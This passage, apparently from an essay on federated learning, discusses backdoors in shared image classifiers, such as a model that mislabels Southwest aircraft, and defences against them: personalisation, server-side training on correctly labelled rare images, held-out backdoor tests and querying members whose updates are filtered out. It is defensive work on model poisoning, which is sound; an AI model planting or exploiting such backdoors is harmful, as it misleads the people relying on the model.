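With personalised models, each client trains the shared model further on its own pictures and keeps the result. The client with the WOW planes could get a model that recognises them even if the server rejected every update it sent. Personalisation does much less for people exposed to the backdoor. They could train the mistake away if they had plenty of correctly labelled Southwest photographs, but someone photographing such a plane for the first time has none. Further training on other pictures, as in *Hammer and Anvil*,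 might remove the mistake but isn't certain to.

The most direct remedy is to collect the correctly labelled rare images that erase the backdoor. If the server trains on these images itself after each round, no filter can exclude them, and the model also works better for people with similar images. The operator can set some aside to test for a backdoor.

This protects only the kinds of image that the operator thinks of, and there are many airlines and styles of handwriting. Rejected updates could help the operator find the kinds it has missed. In a small consortium, if the filter keeps rejecting one member's updates, the operator can ask that member what is unusual about its data. An archive could explain that its digits come from parish registers and supply a few dozen for someone to check and add to the server's collection.
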